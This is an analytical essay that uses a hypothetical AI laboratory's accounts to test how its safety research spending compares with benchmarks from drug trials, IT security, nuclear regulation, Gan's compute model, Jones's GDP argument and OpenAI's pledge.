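When research gets cheaper, spending becomes a weaker guide to how much research gets done. Suppose a laboratory doubles its R&D budget from $10 billion to $20 billion from one year to the next and keeps safety research at $600 million, so that safety's share falls from 6% to 3%. Every project costs $1 million in the first year, but AI agents cut the cost of a safety project to $100,000 in the second.

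| | First year | Second year, only safety research gets cheaper | Second year, both kinds get cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Safety projects | 600 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Capability projects | 9,400 | 19,400 | 194,000 |
| Capability projects per safety project | 16 | 3 | 32 |

Safety research grows tenfold in both versions of the second year, although its share halves. But if agents make capability research cheaper too, safety research falls further behind it. Judging whether 3% is enough would require knowing how productive each kind of research had become. Agents may help capability research more, because gains in capability are often easier to recognize than gains in safety.

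Cheaper research doesn't necessarily justify a smaller budget, either. If agents can do useful work without years of training, the field can use more money than it could when every project needed another researcher. The limit may then be how quickly people can check the agents' work. Suppose agents produce 10,000 results a year for $1,000 each, and a researcher needs ten hours to check each one. The agents cost $10 million, but the checking takes about 50 full-time researchers, who cost $25 million at $500,000 each. A requirement to spend a share of compute on safety wouldn't count the checking, which is more than two thirds of the total cost.

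## One laboratory judged by every benchmark

A hypothetical laboratory spends $10 billion a year on R&D and gives 6% of it, or $600 million, to safety research. The results don't apply to any real company. The 6% is based on Anthropic's estimate of safety's share of its R&D compute, but here it is a share of money, which is easier to compare with drug companies' budgets.

To try other ways of measuring the share, we need the rest of the laboratory's accounts.

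| Spending | Amount | Part spent on safety |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $7 billion | $300 million on research, $100 million on testing |
| R&D staff | $3 billion | $300 million on research, $100 million on testing |
| Compute for customers | $3.5 billion | $400 million on safeguards |
| Everything else | $6.5 billion | None |
| Total | $20 billion | $1.2 billion |

Compute accounts for half of safety research spending but 70% of all R&D spending. That fits Anthropic's caution, reported by IT之家, that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. In Larsen and Dean's sample accounts, misuse classifiers use as much compute as safety research does, so the $400 million for safeguards is not extravagant.

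The invented laboratory has revenue of about $19 billion, which covers about 96% of its operating costs. This ratio matches Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The laboratory employs 3,000 people in R&D at $1 million each, including overheads, and 300 of them do safety research. For comparison, Anthropic had 5,300 employees of all kinds in September.

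### What each percentage would require

The next table applies every percentage to the $10 billion R&D budget, whatever it originally measured.

| Benchmark | Share | Required spending | Result for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT security, retail and hospitality | 5.8% | $580 million | $20 million over |
| Drugs, Phase I trials only | 7% | $700 million | $100 million short |
| IT security, EU survey | 9% | $900 million | $300 million short |
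| IT security, US survey | 10.9% | $1.09 billion | $490 million short |
| Gan's model | 14.8% | $1.48 billion | $880 million short |
| Drugs, narrow share | 18% | $1.8 billion | $1.2 billion short |
| OpenAI's promise | 20% | $2 billion | $1.4 billion short |
| Nuclear plants, midpoint of an unconfirmed range | 25% | $2.5 billion | $1.9 billion short |
| The quarter proposed for AI in 2026 | 25% | $2.5 billion | $1.9 billion short |
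| The third proposed by Bengio and colleagues | 33% | $3.3 billion | $2.7 billion short |
| Drugs, all human trials | 52% | $5.2 billion | $4.6 billion short |

The laboratory barely passes one benchmark and fails ten. That count means little because the rows are not independent. The figure of one quarter appears twice, partly because ptd took its figure for AI from the one for nuclear plants. Aircraft certification has no row because no reliable percentage exists for it.

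Several results change when we apply the percentage to the right denominator. Security spending is measured as a share of the IT budget. If all of the laboratory's compute counts as IT, its IT budget is at least $10.5 billion, and it would have to spend $1.14 billion to match the US survey's 10.9%. But the same survey also put security at 0.69% of revenue, which the laboratory could match with only $131 million. So the laboratory can be $545 million short based on its IT budget or $469 million over based on its revenue.

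Nuclear power offers a similar choice of benchmarks. The benchmark of a quarter of construction cost suggests a large shortfall. But the regulatory costs of running a plant are 2% to 5% of revenue, which for the laboratory would be $380 million to $950 million, and its $600 million is within that range.

The laboratory does worse against the proposals based on compute. Its safety research uses $300 million of compute, or 2.9% of the total. Gan's 14.77% would require $1.55 billion, and a quarter would require $2.6 billion. Lifland and colleagues would start their minimum at about 5%, a level they chose to be tolerable, and the laboratory would still fall $225 million short.

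But 2.9% would exceed what the two narrower readings of OpenAI's promise require, which is 2% and 0.5% of four years' compute if compute triples every year. The laboratory would fall short only under the broadest reading, which requires a fifth of all compute every year.

### Why 1% of GDP is not one company's target

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, which is 31 times the laboratory's R&D budget and over 500 times its spending on safety research. The target also grows with GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put real growth at an annual rate of 4.3%. A year of growth at that rate would raise the target by about $13 billion, more than the laboratory's entire R&D budget.

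Its size alone wouldn't rule it out, since a company could in principle be that far behind. But Jones asks what a whole society should give up to protect its members' lives, which could include economic growth as well as money for research. To get a figure for one company, someone has to decide who should bear that sacrifice and what counts toward it.

Here is one way to divide it.

1. Taxpayers pay half, because everyone benefits from a lower risk. Their $155 billion comes to about $460 per American.
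2. Companies that use AI compute pay the other $155 billion, in proportion to how much they use.
3. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The laboratory spends about a fifth of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026, so its share is roughly 2% to 3%. At 2.5%, it owes $3.9 billion.
4. The laboratory already spends $1.2 billion on safety research, testing and safeguards, all of which should reduce the risk. It owes another $2.7 billion.

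The full $3.9 billion would add 37% to the laboratory's compute bill, in effect a tax on compute. Gan notes that Jones's paper ends with the question of whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

To set a target for safety research alone, we also need to know how much of the $310 billion should go to research. The laboratory's $600 million would cover its share of the research spending only if research made up no more than about 15% of the total.

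Dividing the cost differently can reverse the conclusion. If taxpayers paid 90% of the total, the laboratory would owe $775 million and would already be spending more than enough. If only the leading developers had to pay the companies' half, the laboratory's bill would more than double, to over $7.7 billion, because Epoch AI thinks those developers together use less than half of the world's AI compute. The US government also couldn't easily tax chips in China, so everyone else would have to pay more.

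I chose the even split in step 1 for simplicity.

 

Nothing in Jones's model favours that split over any other, because the model treats society as a single payer.

### Changing one accounting choice at a time

The table compares the laboratory with two benchmarks, the 9% from the EU security survey and the 25% proposed for AI, holding each benchmark fixed while the accounting changes.

| Accounting choice | Calculation | Safety share | Against 9% | Against 25% |
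|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research as a share of R&D money | $600 million of $10 billion | 6% | $300 million short | $1.9 billion short |
| Add testing and safeguards | $1.2 billion of $10 billion | 12% | $300 million over | $1.3 billion short |
| Divide by total spending | $600 million of $20 billion | 3% | $1.2 billion short | $4.4 billion short |
| Divide by revenue | $600 million of $19 billion | 3.2% | $1.1 billion short | $4.15 billion short |
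| Count R&D compute only | $300 million of $7 billion | 4.3% | $330 million short | $1.45 billion short |
| Count R&D staff only | $300 million of $3 billion | 10% | $30 million over | $450 million short |

Counting staff instead of compute changes the share most, raising it from 4.3% to 10%. Adding testing and safeguards to the numerator doubles the original 6%. But the $400 million for safeguards isn't part of R&D, so it has to be added to the denominator too, which makes the true figure about 11.5%. Dividing by total spending instead of R&D halves the share.

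Dividing by revenue would give a very different answer if the laboratory had finances like Anthropic's in 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was less than half of its expenses. With that ratio, the laboratory's revenue would be about $9.3 billion, and the same spending on safety research would be 6.5% of revenue instead of 3.2%, making the laboratory look twice as careful.

The laboratory meets the 9% benchmark only if it counts staff or adds testing and safeguards. In every row, its share falls below both the narrow drug benchmark of 18% and the 25% benchmark.

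The choice of benchmark matters more than any of these accounting choices. A press officer could compare the 12% with the 5.8% of IT budgets that retailers and hotels spend on security, and conclude that the laboratory spends twice the benchmark. A critic could divide safety compute by all compute, get 2.9%, compare it with the 52% that drug companies spend on trials, and conclude that the laboratory spends about an eighteenth of what it should. The two verdicts differ by a factor of about 38. A factor of about 4 comes from the accounting and a factor of 9 from the benchmarks.

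The only other accounting choice that could matter as much is whether to count work that improves both safety and capability. The laboratory's $600 million, like Anthropic's estimate, leaves this work out. If it cost $1.9 billion, about a fifth of the remaining R&D budget, counting it as safety research would raise the share from 6% to 25%. The laboratory would then meet the proposed quarter without changing any of its projects. Someone judging a real laboratory should therefore ask about mixed work before debating whether to divide by revenue or total spending.

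### Which comparisons hold

The four tests for a comparison are whether the activity, the denominator and the harm are similar, and whether the comparison industry spent enough. The first three also matter for the proposals made for AI, but the fourth doesn't apply because those proposals have no comparison industry.

| Comparison | Same activity? | Same denominator? | Similar harm? | Enough spending there? | Main reason |
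|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, all human trials | Testing only | Yes | No | Unclear | Trials test finished products, and many mainly measure whether a drug works. |
| Drugs, narrow share | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear | The 18% depends on a guess about toxicology and safety monitoring. |
| Aircraft certification | Mostly testing | No figure | No | Probably | Manufacturers apply methods that others paid to develop. |
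| Nuclear plants | No | No | Closest | Disputed | The money largely buys equipment for one plant, and the percentage is unconfirmed. |
| IT security | Safeguards only | No | No | Doubtful | Companies buy existing protection, often to comply with regulation. |
| Gan's model | Yes | All compute | Yes | No industry to check | The share depends on how much service customers may lose, not on the danger. |
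| A fifth, a quarter or a third | Mostly | Varies | Yes | No industry to check | Nobody derived these shares from what safety research achieves. |
| 1% of GDP | Partly | No | Yes | No industry to check | It covers everything a society might give up to reduce the risk. |

Drug companies spend 52% of their R&D money on human trials, and that share can serve as a check on the laboratory's testing. The laboratory spends 2% of its R&D money on safety testing. Tests of how useful its models are should count too, and if they cost another $500 million, the total would rise to 7%. The remaining gap wouldn't prove neglect, since computer tests are cheap, but it would be a good reason to ask what the tests could have missed. The narrow drug share can't serve as a check until companies report toxicology and safety monitoring separately.

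IT security budgets can provide a rough floor for spending on safeguards and theft prevention, but not on research. At 9% of the laboratory's compute bill, the floor is $945 million. If the laboratory spent $300 million on preventing the theft of its models, on top of its $400 million on safeguards, it would be $245 million short. The shortfall might be justified, since a few huge data centres may be cheaper to protect than thousands of office computers. But a company whose failures could hurt millions of outsiders should have to explain why it spends proportionally less than an ordinary hospital or power company.

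The Gordon–Loeb ceiling, where it applies, could show only that the laboratory spends too much. The laboratory's $600 million exceeds the ceiling if the expected loss is below $1.6 billion a year. For a $1 trillion disaster, that means an annual probability below about 0.16%.

Jones's calculation can show whether society should spend more or less. A government that puts the risk at 5%, and believes spending works as well as Jones assumed, has reason to spend far more than it does now. The government can't conclude from this that a particular laboratory should spend more on research, since a different measure might reduce the risk more cheaply.

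Under Gan's model, capability research is probably the better source of extra safety compute for this laboratory, unless customers could later use nearly all the chips it would free. Capability research uses $6.6 billion of the laboratory's compute, or 63%, just under the 64% above which the model always favours taking compute from capability research. In Gan's main case, once safety has 14.77% of compute, taking another percentage point from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or about three days. A percentage point of this laboratory's compute is worth $105 million a year.

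The one-third share proposed by Bengio and colleagues also indicates a direction, because it reflects many leading scientists' view that spending should rise a great deal. Lifland and colleagues' minimum could work as a legal floor, but they chose its level partly according to how much they want to slow AI development. The laboratory can't use either figure to determine how much safety research is enough.

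Neither the nuclear figure of a quarter nor OpenAI's pledge of a fifth is useful for judging whether spending is adequate. The nuclear figure needs a reliable source before anyone can test the comparison. Outsiders can criticise OpenAI for breaking its pledge, but the pledge gives no reason to think that another company should spend the same share.
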